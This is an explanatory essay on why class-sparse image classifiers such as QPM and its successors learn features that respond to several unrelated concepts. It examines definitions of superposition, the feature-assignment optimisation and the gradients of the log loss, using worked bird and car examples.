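# Why class-sparse neural classifiers learn features that stand for several concepts

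## The claim and the terms it uses

An image classifier gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as a list of bird species. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures and score each label using a large set of intermediate numbers. A ResNet-50, a standard network of this kind, has 2,048 such numbers, and all of them contribute to every label's score, so nobody can read the reason for a label from them.

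One response is to build a classifier with far fewer connections. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) describes the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM), which typically keeps 50 of the numbers and gives each label just five. This makes it easy to compare two species. In one QPM, the bronzed cowbird and the shiny cowbird share four numbers, and the number that separates them responds to the bronzed cowbird's red eye, which people also use to tell them apart. But that number also responds to other things in species less similar to the cowbird, so it would be wrong to read it as "red eye" everywhere.

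This is the usual situation. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) split each number in trained QPMs into its separate meanings. On bird photographs, they found a number that responds both to white seabirds, such as the glaucous-winged gull, and to sparrows. On a mixed collection of birds and cars, they found single numbers that respond to both. Numbers averaged more than two meanings in every configuration they tried. Polysemanticity means one number having several unrelated meanings, and they concluded that "some degree of polysemanticity is always an efficient solution to the training problem".

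That sentence opens with "it seems like", and the hedge is needed. The configurations are all QPMs built on a ResNet-50, across four datasets, with different numbers of features in total and per class. (The paper covers other architectures elsewhere, at the standard settings.) The figure of two is also an average, and some individual features kept a single meaning, so "always" is much stronger than the data support. A year earlier, the QPM paper made the milder claim that mixed features were likely "an effective solution to the training objective". Both "effective" and "efficient" are imprecise here, and much of the possible disagreement about the claim is over what these words mean.

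### Features, concepts and scores

A *feature* is a number the network computes from an image and passes to its last layer. It might be near 3 when a bird has a red eye and near 0 otherwise. A *concept* is a distinct property of the data that a feature can respond to, such as a red eye or a car's headlight. A feature that responds to one concept is *monosemantic*, and a feature that responds to several unrelated concepts is *polysemantic*.

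A concept does not need a name in any human language. Norrenbrock and colleagues give the example of black and brown in the MonoQPM paper. A measure based on words would count both as the single concept "dark", while the network may represent them as two quite different things that happen to raise the same feature.

Other researchers use the same words differently, so anyone who reads both literatures has to translate the terms. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of very small networks that shaped most later work on the subject, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use "feature" for the property in the data and "neuron" for the number that responds to it. They consider three working definitions of a feature but don't commit firmly to any of them.

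The *logit* of a class is the score it receives before the network turns scores into probabilities. In a QPM, it is the sum of the values of the class's five features. If, in round numbers, an active feature is worth 3 and an inactive one 0, an image that activates all five western gull features gives that class a logit of 15. To get probabilities, the network raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results for all classes.

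Training minimises the *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. The scores of the wrong classes affect the loss only through the probability they take away from the true class.

*Interference* is the score that a class receives because a shared feature responded to a concept the class does not have. Suppose a gull and a sparrow share a feature that responds to either white plumage or a streaked back. A photograph of the gull activates it. The sparrow has no other active feature and should score 0, but it scores 3. If these are the only two classes, the sparrow's probability rises from about 3 in ten million to about 6 in a million, which hardly changes the log loss.

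Interference barely raises the loss when it falls on an unlikely class, but the same 3 points can raise it a lot when they fall on a close rival. If a closely related gull already has a score of 12, the extra 3 points tie the two gulls at 15. The probability of the true class drops from 0.95 to 0.5, and the log loss rises from 0.05 to 0.69.

### Mixed features without superposition

Discussions of polysemanticity usually also involve *superposition*, which means storing more concepts than there are dimensions (here, features) by giving the concepts overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training a small network to compress five concepts into two numbers and then recover them. The network stored only the two most important concepts when the concepts were present most of the time. When each concept was rare, it stored more than two, with some confusion between them.

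Superposition can produce polysemantic features, but a feature can be polysemantic without it. The examples below use a network with two features and up to three concepts. Each pair of numbers gives the responses of feature 1 and feature 2 to a picture containing only that concept.

| Arrangement | White plumage | Headlight | Red eye | Polysemantic features | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
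| One concept per feature | (1, 0) | absent | (0, 1) | none | no |
| Either-or | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | feature 1 | no |
| Rotated | (0.71, 0.71) | absent | (0.71, −0.71) | both | no |
| Overlapping directions | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) | both | yes |

The either-or arrangement is the one that matters for a QPM. Feature 1 goes up if the picture shows white plumage or a headlight, and neither concept affects feature 2. Feature 1 is polysemantic, even though each concept uses only one feature. We cannot tell from feature 1 alone which of the two concepts was in the picture.

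The rotated arrangement has two concepts and two features, so each concept could have its own feature. Each concept nevertheless activates both features, because its direction lies between the two features' axes. The two concept directions are at right angles, and a later layer can recover both concepts perfectly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give this case as the reason for defining superposition by the directions of concepts instead of by what single neurons respond to.

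Recovery is imperfect when directions overlap. A later layer reads a concept by measuring how far the two numbers point in its direction. If only a red eye is present, the reading for white plumage is −0.5 when it should be 0, and a layer that sets negative values to zero removes the error. If white plumage and a red eye are both present, the reading for plumage is 0.5 when it should be 1, and the error remains. The superposition literature also calls this kind of error interference. It is tolerable as long as the concepts seldom occur together.

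In the MonoQPM paper, Norrenbrock and colleagues say that a QPM's design prevents superposition on the final features, because the last layer either counts a feature for a class or ignores it, and so cannot untangle overlapping directions. The QPM paper makes the weaker claim that the design "likely prohibits" it. Whether a QPM is free of superposition also depends on the definition. Elhage and colleagues at one point say superposition "simply means that there are more features than dimensions", in their sense of "feature". By that definition, a QPM with 50 features and over a hundred concepts would have superposition. Shi and colleagues require both overlapping directions and a single decoder that recovers each concept to within a stated error. White plumage and headlights in the either-or arrangement have identical directions, so they fail the second requirement, at least if the decoder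 has no other information.

The stricter definitions seem more useful because they separate an observation from one explanation of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the same separation, listing polysemanticity among the foundational concepts and superposition among the hypotheses. Under the stricter definitions, we can say that overlapping directions do not explain the mixed features at the end of a QPM. This argument does not extend to the earlier layers, which are those of an ordinary network.

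### What "efficient" could mean

A strong reading of the claim is that mixed features give a lower loss than any monosemantic alternative of the same size. Testing this would require comparing an ordinary QPM with one that has 50 single-concept features and is trained as well as possible. The MonoQPM paper instead compares each QPM with a split version of itself. On the bird dataset CUB-2011, the split version has about 129 concepts where the original had 50 features. Because the split version uses a larger description of each image, the result doesn't show which kind of 50-feature model would have the lower loss.

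Mixed features might instead be easier to learn than the alternatives. With 200 species, five features per species and 50 features in total, the average feature serves 20 species and has to be high for all of them. Norrenbrock and colleagues argue that a feature could learn to recognise each of these species separately, but that a few simple properties shared among them would do the same job and be easier to learn. This is plausible, but no experiment in the paper isolates it. The argument also compares a few concepts only with 20 species detectors, so it doesn't explain why training does not arrive at a single concept common to all 20. Perhaps there is often no such concept.

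A solution that training reaches easily is also not necessarily the best one. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons came to represent several concepts largely by chance. Random starting values put several concepts on one neuron, and training then reinforced the overlap, even though the network had enough capacity to keep the concepts apart. Such a mixed feature is a stable result of training, but the network did not need it to perform well.

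The weakest reading is that mixing *raises the loss too little for training to remove it*. The evidence for this is fairly direct. On CUB-2011 the log loss was 0.69 both before and after the split, while another measure of prediction quality, more sensitive to stray score on unlikely classes, improved clearly. That fits the gull and sparrow example above. However, the splitting method leaves the network itself untouched and by design never changes the top-ranked class, so the result shows that the interference added little to the loss, but not what a network trained for separate features would have done. If this reading is the full explanation, "efficient" is too strong a word, because training would simply leave the mixture in place, with no sign that the mixture helps.

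### Competing readings of the result

It is unclear how far the finding generalizes. Mixed features could be a general property of efficient networks, so that any network that does its job efficiently would have them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, leans toward this view, suggesting that polysemanticity "may be an efficient coding strategy under dimension pressure". But dimension pressure is a substantial condition. It means that a network has more to represent than it has room for, and a QPM is deliberately short of features.

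So the mixing could result from the compactness limits, which cap the total number of features and the number per class, and it might fade with looser limits. The MonoQPM counts generally rise as more classes share each feature, as this explanation predicts, but they stay above two even at the loosest limits tested, which it does not obviously predict.

The finding could also be partly a product of how concepts are counted. On CUB-2011, the average ranged from 2.47 to 3.37 concepts per feature, depending on the statistical rule used to choose the number. Human judgement is a weak check on these counts. On ImageNet, the average QPM feature is used for 100 of the 1,000 classes, and Norrenbrock and colleagues point out that no human could name one concept equally important to all 100. Such a feature would look mixed to us even if it represented a single concept in the network. Features that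 respond to both birds and cars are the hardest to explain this way, because colour is about the only property the two groups could share, and cars of the same model come in many colours.

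## How a class-sparse classifier is built

A QPM starts as an ordinary dense network. In the QPM paper, Norrenbrock and colleagues train that network, choose 50 of its 2,048 features and assign five of them to each class. They then fix the assignment and train the network again so that the features adapt to it. These numbers are for a ResNet-50, which they use for most of their experiments. Most of the examples below concern CUB-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species with 5,994 training and 5,794 test images.

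### Training the dense model

For each feature, a ResNet-50 first computes a *feature map*, a coarse grid of numbers that records how strongly the network responds at each place in the picture. The feature's value is the average of this map. The map helps with interpretation because it shows which part of the bird the value came from.

The starting network has already learned to classify ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. For the bird dataset, Norrenbrock and colleagues train it for another 150 passes through the images. They minimise the log loss plus a second term, the *feature diversity loss*. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn designed this term in *Take 5* (2023) to make every feature capture a different concept.

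The term works on one image at a time. It rescales each feature map so that the entries are positive and add up to one, and then gives more weight to maps whose features are large and matter for the predicted class. At each grid position it keeps only the highest value across all the maps. The loss is minus the sum of these highest values. Suppose two equally weighted features each respond at a single grid position. The loss is −1 if the positions coincide, because only one value counts, and −2 if they differ. Training therefore spreads the features over different parts of the bird. In Norrenbrock and colleagues' tests on CUB-2011, the term left the dense model's accuracy at 86.6% but raised the accuracy of a version cut down to 50 features from 83.4% to 84.0%.

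The diversity loss does less to prevent mixed features than its purpose suggests, because it compares features only within a single image. A feature could respond to a white wing on gulls and a streaked back on sparrows without penalty, as long as the other features respond elsewhere in each image. On ImageNet, Norrenbrock and colleagues also skip this training stage to save computation, so selection starts from features trained without the diversity loss.

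### Choosing and assigning the features

The choice of features and their assignment to classes come from a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem whose objective includes products of two unknowns. Here every unknown is 0 or 1. For each feature *d*, s(d) is 1 if the QPM keeps the feature. For each class *c* and feature *d*, W(c,d) is 1 if the feature counts for the class. With 200 classes and 2,048 features, that makes 411,648 unknowns. The program maximises

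Z = Σ A(c,d)·W(c,d)·s(d) − Σ R(d,d′)·s(d)·s(d′) + Σ b(d)·s(d)

where each sum runs over all classes and features that appear in it.

A(c,d) is the correlation, across the training images, between the value of feature d and whether the image belongs to class c. The first sum is therefore large when the features assigned to classes have high values for those classes and low values for most others.

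R(d,d′) penalizes keeping two similar features. Similarity is measured by the cosine between the two features' lists of correlations with the 200 classes. Similarities below a threshold incur no penalty. Norrenbrock and colleagues set this threshold at about the lowest value that allows 50 features to be chosen without any penalty.

b(d) is higher for features whose maps have a sharp peak, which favours features that respond to one small part of the picture. A user can replace this bias with another preference. On a version of the bird dataset with misleading backgrounds, a bias towards features near the centre of the image raised accuracy from 64.7% to 68.9%.

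The solution also has to meet several constraints:

- The QPM keeps exactly 50 features.
- Every class has exactly five of them.
- No two classes have the same five.

The last constraint is needed because two classes with the same five features would have identical logits on every image. Equal numbers of features matter because a logit is a plain sum. If each active feature adds 3 to a logit, a class with seven features could reach 21 and a class with three could reach at most 9, so the model would need a correction for each class. Norrenbrock and colleagues tried requiring five features only on average and adding a correction, and accuracy on CUB-2011 fell from 85.1% to 84.3%.

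The full problem is too hard to solve exactly, so Norrenbrock and colleagues first require only the right total number of assignments, then add constraints for the classes that have too few features or duplicate another class. This usually takes less than four hours for the birds and about 11 hours for ImageNet. They also spent three days on a stricter version for the birds, which raised the objective by 0.5% but produced a classifier that was 0.1 percentage points less accurate. So the assignment is close to the best one for this objective, but the objective is only a rough guide to accuracy.

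The objective scores each pairing of a class with a feature separately, and no term depends on why a feature is high for the classes that share it. This omission seems more important for the question of mixed features than what the objective includes. An idealised feature that is on for every image of 20 species and off for the other 180 has a correlation of about 0.21 with each of the 20. The correlation is the same whether all 20 species have white plumage or ten are white seabirds and ten are sparrows, so the objective does not favour the feature with a single meaning.

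### Fine-tuning and accuracy

After solving the program, Norrenbrock and colleagues fix the assignment and train the network for another 40 passes through the images. The last layer is now a fixed set of zeros and ones, so training changes only the layers that compute the features. A feature assigned to a species now has to become high for it, even if the two correlated only modestly in the dense model. This pressure is a central reason features end up mixed.

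The adaptation improves accuracy. In the *Take 5* experiments, which used an earlier kind of last layer, fine-tuning raised a 50-feature model's accuracy on CUB-2011 from 81.7% to 84.0%.

The finished QPM is nearly as accurate as the dense model. With a ResNet-50, it scores 85.1% on CUB-2011 against 86.6% for the dense model, 91.8% against 92.1% on Stanford Cars (a dataset of 196 car models), and 74.2% against 76.1% on ImageNet. The difference on CUB-2011 is about 87 of the 5,794 test images, and the difference on Stanford Cars is similar in size to the variation between training runs. The last layer for CUB-2011 shrinks from 409,600 adjustable weights to 1,000 connections that all have the same weight.

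These are good results for such a small last layer, but they don't show that 50 numbers are enough to recognise birds in any simple sense. A full ResNet-50 still produces those numbers, and fine-tuning lets it do the difficult computation before the last layer.

### Why both limits are needed

A QPM limits the total number of features to 50 and the number per class to five. If it limited only the total, a class could use all 50 features with 50 different weights, and its description would be hard to read. Norrenbrock and colleagues base the limit of five on a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, who put the number of items people can handle at once at seven plus or minus two.

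If only the number of features per class is limited, features tend to become detectors of single classes. In the idealised case above, a feature that is on for just one species has a correlation of 1 with it, compared with 0.21 for a feature shared by 20 species, so the best choice for each species would be five detectors of its own. Limiting the total to 50 features makes sharing worthwhile, because a single-species detector adds about 1 to the objective, while a feature shared by 20 species adds about 4.3 across all of them.

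PIP-Net, a classifier that Nauta and colleagues published in 2023, keeps the connections of each class sparse but does not tightly limit the total number of features. On CUB-2011 it uses 731 features, with about 12 per class, so the average feature serves only 3.3 species. Norrenbrock and colleagues measured how much of a feature's total activity falls on its most closely related class. The average was 24% for PIP-Net and 3% for QPM, and some PIP-Net features reached 99%. A feature that just means "this species of gull" explains very little when used to describe that gull. PIP-Net was also less accurate than QPM, at 82.0%.

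A near class detector is unlikely to mix unrelated concepts because only one class uses it. Limiting the total number of features avoids these detectors, but it also requires each feature to serve many classes, whether or not those classes have anything in common.

### From the SLDD-Model to DINO-QPM

QPM belongs to a series of models from one group in Hannover. *Take 5*, a 2022 workshop paper, presented the earliest, the SLDD-Model (for "sparse low-dimensional decision"). It already had 50 features and an average of five per class. Norrenbrock and colleagues chose the features one at a time with an adapted version of glm-saga, an existing method for fitting sparse last layers. The weights could be any positive or negative number, and each class had a constant added to its score. This made classes hard to compare, because two species could use the same features in different proportions.

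*Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) allows only three relationships between a class and a feature: positive, negative or none. They argue that the resulting equal weights also discourage class detectors. If a feature had a weight of 0.9 for one gull and 0.1 for several others, increasing the feature would mostly raise the first gull's score, and training could turn it into a detector for that species. With equal weights, increasing the feature raises all the gulls' scores by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

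Q-SENN also repeats the cycle of assignment and fine-tuning several times, which is meant to remove connections based on accidental patterns. There is fairly good evidence that this works. On the bird dataset with misleading backgrounds, Norrenbrock and colleagues report 67.3% accuracy for Q-SENN, 64.1% for the SLDD-Model and 39.4% for a dense model.

QPM replaced the step-by-step selection with the quadratic program, gave every class exactly five features, and dropped both the added constants and the negative weights. Without negative weights, a QPM can't describe a class by a feature the class lacks. If every bird species but one had a black beak, the simplest way to describe the exception would be a negative connection to "black beak". A QPM might instead have to connect all the other species to that feature.

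*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) makes similar classes easier to compare. In a QPM for the birds, only about 26 of the 19,900 pairs of species share four of their five features, as the two cowbirds do. CHiQPM adds a constraint that produces at least 100 such pairs at its usual setting. It is the first model in the series whose assignment directly takes into account how similar two classes are.

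The new constraint also exposed a problem with training. When two classes share all but one feature, making a shared feature larger raises both scores equally and hardly changes the log loss, so training acts almost entirely on the feature that separates them. In a worked example with typical activations, Norrenbrock and colleagues calculated a gradient (how strongly training changes a feature) about 4,000 times larger for the separating feature than for the shared ones. They argue that this makes the separating feature respond to other concepts of the class as well. CHiQPM therefore adds a loss that rewards all the features of the true class together and discourages the rest, and it sets negative feature values to zero. With the new loss, the share of features active on a test image fell from 39.9% to 22.3%, at the same accuracy.

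*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) starts from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, which describes each small patch of an image by a long list of numbers. DINOv2 stays fixed while a small added network learns to turn these lists into feature maps. The usual procedure then selects and assigns the features. Two further penalties keep the maps mostly empty, so that features respond to the bird more than to the background.

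| Model | Weights in the last layer | Features per class | CUB-2011 | Stanford Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLDD-Model | any number | 5 on average | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% |
| Q-SENN | positive, negative or none | 5 on average | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% |
| QPM | 0 or 1 | exactly 5 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |
| CHiQPM | 0 or 1 | exactly 5 | 85.3% | 91.9% | 75.3% |
| DINO-QPM | 0 or 1 | exactly 5 | 88.3% | 94.0% | not reported |

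The first four rows use a ResNet-50 and photographs cropped to the bird. DINO-QPM starts from DINOv2 and uses uncropped photographs, on which a ResNet-50 QPM scores only 82.9%. Much of DINO-QPM's advantage probably comes from DINOv2, since an ordinary dense layer on top of DINOv2 reaches 87.9% on the birds. Zimmermann and colleagues also report the same accuracy for a version with 40 features and four per class.

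Across the ResNet-50 models, accuracy on the bird images rose by less than one point. The larger change was that the last layer became easier to read, because a set of five features for each class replaced the real-valued weights. None of these steps required a feature to have only one meaning.

### How much room the code has

The average number of classes per feature is the number of connections divided by the number of features. The limits on these two numbers give averages of 20 on CUB-2011, 19.6 on Stanford Cars and 100 on ImageNet. The smaller DINO-QPM also averages 20 on CUB-2011, because both limits are reduced in the same proportion.

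A QPM has far more distinct descriptions available than classes to describe, so a shortage of descriptions doesn't explain why it mixes concepts. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five features out of 50, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes use fewer than one in 2,000 of them. Even 13 features would be enough to give each class a different set of five, since they allow 1,287 combinations.

If there is a shortage, it is of suitable concepts. A set of five features describes a class only if the network can make all five high for that class and keep enough of them low for its rivals. For a feature with a single meaning, this requires one visible property that all of the roughly 20 species using it share and most of the other 180 lack. We can't tell from the number of possible sets how many such properties exist among birds, let alone among the 1,000 assorted classes of ImageNet.

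### Does the design rule out superposition?

The QPM and MonoQPM papers use the same last layer, but only MonoQPM, the later paper, treats the absence of superposition as settled. Norrenbrock and colleagues use that claim to present QPM as a setting for studying polysemanticity in isolation.

The argument holds for one kind of superposition. In the overlapping arrangement from the previous section, white plumage has the direction (1, 0), a headlight (−0.5, 0.87) and a red eye (−0.5, −0.87). A dense layer can detect the red eye with weights of −0.5 and −0.87. A class in a QPM can only count feature 1, feature 2 or both, so a red eye adds −0.5, −0.87 or −1.37 to its score. Since a red eye could not raise any class's score, this arrangement would be useless to a QPM.

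But some overlapping arrangements need no negative or finely adjusted weights. Suppose there are four features and six concepts, and each concept activates a different pair of features, so there are more concepts than dimensions and their directions overlap. A class that adds up the two features of its own concept scores 2 when that concept is present, 1 when a concept that shares one of those features is present instead, and 0 when the concept that uses the other two features is present. A layer whose weights are all 0 or 1 can therefore read this code, with some interference, at least as long as few concepts occur together.

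A QPM already represents its *classes* in this way. Two classes have directions at right angles only if they share no features, and 50 features have room for at most ten such classes with five features each. Every other class must overlap with at least one of those ten. With 20 classes per feature, the average pair shares about 0.48 features, and any unevenness in the assignment raises that figure. The classifier still works because the true class only needs to have the highest score. The superposition argument is mainly about concepts of a different kind from species, but a last layer that can tell apart 200 overlapping classes in 50 dimensions could presumably also use overlapping concepts.

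A QPM probably mostly doesn't spread a concept across several features, because the penalty on similar features and the diversity loss both discourage features from responding to the same thing. Neither rules it out, though, and the MonoQPM procedure isn't designed to detect it, since it splits each feature independently of the others. The cautious wording of 2025 therefore seems better supported. If a QPM did spread concepts this way, superposition would be part of the explanation for its mixed features.

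The limits don't apply to the earlier layers, which can still store concepts in overlapping directions and separate them before computing the 50 features. This is especially clear in DINO-QPM, which leaves the DINOv2 network unchanged, so any superposition already in that network remains.

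## Why training gives a shared feature several concepts

Once the assignment is fixed, whether a feature stands for one concept or several depends on the log loss and on what the network can easily learn. We can calculate the effect of the log loss exactly.

### How the log loss acts on one feature

The *gradient* of the loss with respect to a number is how fast the loss rises as that number rises. Training lowers the number if the gradient is positive and raises it if the gradient is negative. For the logit of a class, the gradient is the class's probability, minus one if the class is the true one. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, derives this standard formula, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) gives the same derivation step by step. If the true class has a probability of 0.7, the gradient for its logit is −0.3, so training raises the logit. If a wrong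 class has a probability of 0.2, the gradient is 0.2, so training lowers its logit.

The step from classes to features is a derivation from this formula, not a result from the QPM papers. In a QPM, raising a feature by some amount raises the logit of every class that uses it by the same amount. The gradient for the feature is therefore the sum of the gradients for those classes:

- If the true class uses feature d, the gradient is P(d) − 1.
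- If it does not, the gradient is P(d).

Here P(d) is the total probability of all the classes that share the feature.

Suppose a photograph shows a western gull. The network assigns a probability of 0.70 to the western gull, 0.15 to another gull and 0.05 to a sparrow. All three species use the feature, and the species that don't use it share the remaining 0.10. P(d), the total probability of the species that use the feature, is therefore 0.90. The gradient is −0.10, so training raises the feature on this photograph. On a photograph of a crow, which does not use the feature, the species that do might have a total probability of 0.04. The gradient is then 0.04, and training lowers the feature slightly.

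If the probabilities are the same, the gradient is the same, regardless of why the feature responded. The gull might activate the feature through white plumage and the sparrow through a streaked back, or both might activate it through a pale belly.

We can also write the probability of the true class as the probability that the photograph shows one of the 20 species that share the feature, times the probability of the true species given that it is one of those 20. The feature adds the same amount to all 20 logits, so it cancels out of the second factor. If the other features stay constant, training therefore fits this feature to predict whether the bird is one of these 20 species.

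We expect such training to produce features that are high for their own species and low for the rest, and it roughly does. In the QPM paper, Norrenbrock and colleagues fitted two bell curves to each feature's values and measured how separate the curves were. On CUB-2011, the average separation was 96.0% for the QPM and 74.4% for the dense model. It's therefore reasonable to treat a QPM's features as either on or off, as the examples below do.

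The full training objective also includes the feature diversity loss and a small penalty on large weights. Neither refers to concepts. If training favours some concepts over others, it is probably because the network can compute them more easily.

### The argument for a few simple concepts

In the MonoQPM paper, Norrenbrock and colleagues compare two ways for a feature to serve all its classes. It could recognise each class separately:

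f(d) ∝ max P(y | X), over all classes y that share feature d

Here X is the picture, and the feature is high if any one of its classes is likely. Or it could respond to concepts:

f(d) ∝ max P(c | X), over all concepts c in the set C(d)

C(d) is the set of concepts that activate the feature. The only condition is that every class sharing the feature has at least one of these concepts. A single concept common to all these classes would satisfy it, but so would one concept for the gulls and another for the sparrows.

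A class may also have more than one of a feature's concepts. In the feature that responds to white seabirds and sparrows, the parakeet auklet, a small seabird, belongs about two thirds to the seabird concept and one third to the sparrow concept.

Norrenbrock and colleagues consider the second solution more efficient because concepts are simpler to learn than classes. The feature should also need far fewer concepts than it has classes, at least when the classes are similar, which the researchers say is typical in a QPM.

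The size of the bird dataset, CUB-2011, supports the argument. It has about 30 training photographs per species, so a detector for one species has about 30 positive examples to learn from, while a detector for a concept found in 12 species has about 360. This advantage should matter less on ImageNet, which has about 1,280 training photographs per class, although the greater simplicity of concepts would still help there.

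The gradient provides another reason to expect shared concepts. The yes-or-no question depends on the *total* probability of the sharing classes, whereas the first formula uses only the probability of the likeliest one. Suppose a photograph clearly shows a white water bird but is too blurred for anyone to name the species, and 12 species that share the feature each have probability 0.08. The first formula gives a low value, 0.08, but the total is 0.96, so the log loss rewards a high value. A detector for white plumage would respond strongly to this photograph.

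### An example with 12 water birds and 8 finches

In this invented example, 12 water birds and 8 finches share a feature. Each active feature is worth 2 and each inactive one 0. The earlier examples used 3, but a lower value makes the drawbacks easier to see. We assume that the true species' other four features always respond correctly and that no other species shares them.

When all five features respond, the true species scores 10, the 19 others that share our feature score 2, and the remaining 180 score 0, which gives a log loss of 0.014. If our feature doesn't respond, the true species scores 8, every other species scores 0, and the log loss is 0.065.

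| What the feature detects | Species covered | Detectors needed | Training photographs per detector | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White plumage | 12 | 1 | 360 | 0.035 |
| White plumage or a thick beak | 20 | 2 | 360 and 240 | 0.014 |
| Each species separately | 20 | 20 | 30 | 0.014 |
| One concept common to all 20 | 20 | 1 | 600 | 0.014 |

The average is over photographs of the 20 species, and it assumes that the detectors make no mistakes.

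A feature that detects only white plumage does badly because it stays off for the finches. On a photograph of a finch, its gradient is about −0.057 while it is off, compared with −0.008 once it responds. Training therefore keeps pushing the feature up on finch photographs until something about finches activates it. This could be a thick beak or any other property that the network can detect and most other species lack.

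The other three solutions have the same log loss because they give the feature the same value on every photograph. They differ only in how hard they are to learn and how many mistakes they make. If 30 photographs are too few to train the species detectors well and they miss one bird in five, their average loss rises to 0.024. If the two concept detectors miss one in 20, theirs rises only to 0.017. These error rates are invented to show how the argument for simple concepts would work in practice.

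By the same reasoning, two narrow concepts can work better than one that all the species share. Suppose all 20 species have a pale belly, but branches or the bird's posture hide it in three photographs out of ten. A feature that detects pale bellies then has an average loss of 0.029, compared with 0.017 for the mixed feature. A pale belly would also be a poor choice if many of the other 180 species had one, because the feature would respond to them too.

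### What the argument leaves open

I think the argument rules out 20 separate species detectors, but a feature can still combine shared concepts with something close to a class detector. On FGVC-Aircraft, a dataset of 100 aircraft types, Norrenbrock and colleagues found some concepts that belonged to just one class. They suggest that the classes in this dataset may have less in common.

The same argument favors a single common concept over several when one exists and is easy to see, because one detector should be easier to learn than two. Norrenbrock and colleagues describe a single shared concept as the fundamental premise of a QPM. They also show two bird features and one car feature that their splitting method did not split, so training does seem to reach this result sometimes.

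Training may produce a feature that stands for one concept when the classes using it share a good one, and for several concepts when they don't. To test this, we would need to know how often a good shared concept exists, which is hard to judge by looking at images. Norrenbrock and colleagues give the example of a feature used for white water birds and for birds resembling flycatchers. It might respond to the eye in all of them, or to a different property in each group. We can't tell which from the pictures alone, but the network's internal activations form two clear clusters, which makes the second more likely.

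The argument also starts from a fixed assignment of features to classes. Once water birds and finches share a feature, something has to activate it for both, but a different assignment might have given them separate features. The clearest case is the mixed dataset of birds and cars, where the quadratic program often assigned the same feature to both bird and car classes, so that feature almost had to become polysemantic.

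The compactness limits would have allowed the 50 features to be divided into 25 for birds and 25 for cars. There are 53,130 ways to choose five features out of 25, far more than either group needs, and each feature would still have served about 40 classes. We don't know how accurate such a QPM would be, and its bird features might still have mixed gulls with finches. But no feature would have mixed birds with cars, a kind of mixing assumed in the argument.

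The mixing might also start before fine-tuning. The quadratic program selects features by their correlations with classes, so a dense-model feature that already responded to both gulls and sparrows could be a good choice for both. Fine-tuning would then preserve and sharpen an existing mixture, and theories of limited capacity in ordinary networks would be needed to explain its origin. The MonoQPM counts describe finished QPMs, so they can't show whether the mixing started before or during fine-tuning.

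### Why interference is cheap

The MonoQPM paper expresses the interference from a mixed feature as a change in the logits:

Δz = f(d) · (1[classes that share feature d] − 1[classes that have concept c])

Each bracketed term is a list with a 1 for every class in the group and a 0 for every other class. Suppose a gull activates the invented feature through its white plumage. All 20 species gain 2 points, but only the 12 water birds have white plumage. Δz is therefore 2 for each of the 8 finches and 0 for every other class.

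These 2 points hardly matter when the gull scores 10. The odds of a finch relative to the gull are e²⁻¹⁰ = e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. In the worst case, the feature raises the scores of all 19 other species and none of them has the concept. Together they then add about 0.006 to the log loss, compared with about 0.001 if the feature had not raised their scores. If it raises only the eight finches' scores, the loss increases by about 0.002.

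In the worst case, one feature raises the log loss by less than 1% of the 0.69 average that Norrenbrock and colleagues measured on CUB-2011. If all five of the gull's features were mixed in this way, each with 19 different species, the total increase would be about 0.027, or 4% of that average. Such small probabilities do affect prediction sets, because they can add up over many unlikely classes.

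The comparison with 0.69 somewhat favors the argument, because that figure comes from test photographs, and the loss on the training photographs, which drives training, is probably lower. It might be better to compare the interference with the loss added when a feature fails to respond. In the example, a feature that stays off when it should be on adds about 0.050 to the log loss, roughly nine times as much as the worst-case interference from a feature that responds for the wrong reason.

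Interference also increases the loss more on difficult photographs. Suppose two of the gull's features are hidden, so that it scores 6 instead of 10. The most that interference from one feature can add to the loss then rises from 0.005 to about 0.18. Fine-tuning makes such reduced scores more common because it uses *dropout*, a standard technique that switches off a random 10% of the features at each step. At that rate, at least one of a class's five features is missing about 41% of the time. Still, splitting the features left the average log loss unchanged, although improvements on some photographs might have offset worse results on others.

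The log loss rises quickly as a rival class shares more features with the true class, because each additional shared feature multiplies the rival's odds by about 7.4. A single rival that shares four features adds about 0.13 to the loss, twenty times the combined effect of 19 rivals that share one feature each. Norrenbrock and colleagues conclude that interference must mainly affect classes with low scores, because training would otherwise probably have prevented it.

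That conclusion seems right, but training can't prevent the interference by lowering the shared feature, because the gradient P(d) − 1 is never positive when the true class uses that feature. Training has to separate the gull and the finch through the features they don't share, as with the near-identical classes in CHiQPM.

Suppose the classifier assigns a probability of 0.6 to the gull, 0.3 to a finch that shares the feature, and 0.1 to species without the feature. The gradient is −0.4 for a feature that only the gull uses and 0.3 for one that only the finch uses. For the shared feature, it is the sum of these, which is only −0.1.

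Interference adds little to the log loss, which explains why unrelated classes can share a feature without much harm, but not why training would give the feature two concepts rather than one for a given list of classes. If the gull and the finch both activated the feature through a pale belly, the finch would still gain 2 points on every photograph of the gull. We would not call this interference, since the finch does have a pale belly, but the logits and the log loss would be the same as with two concepts.

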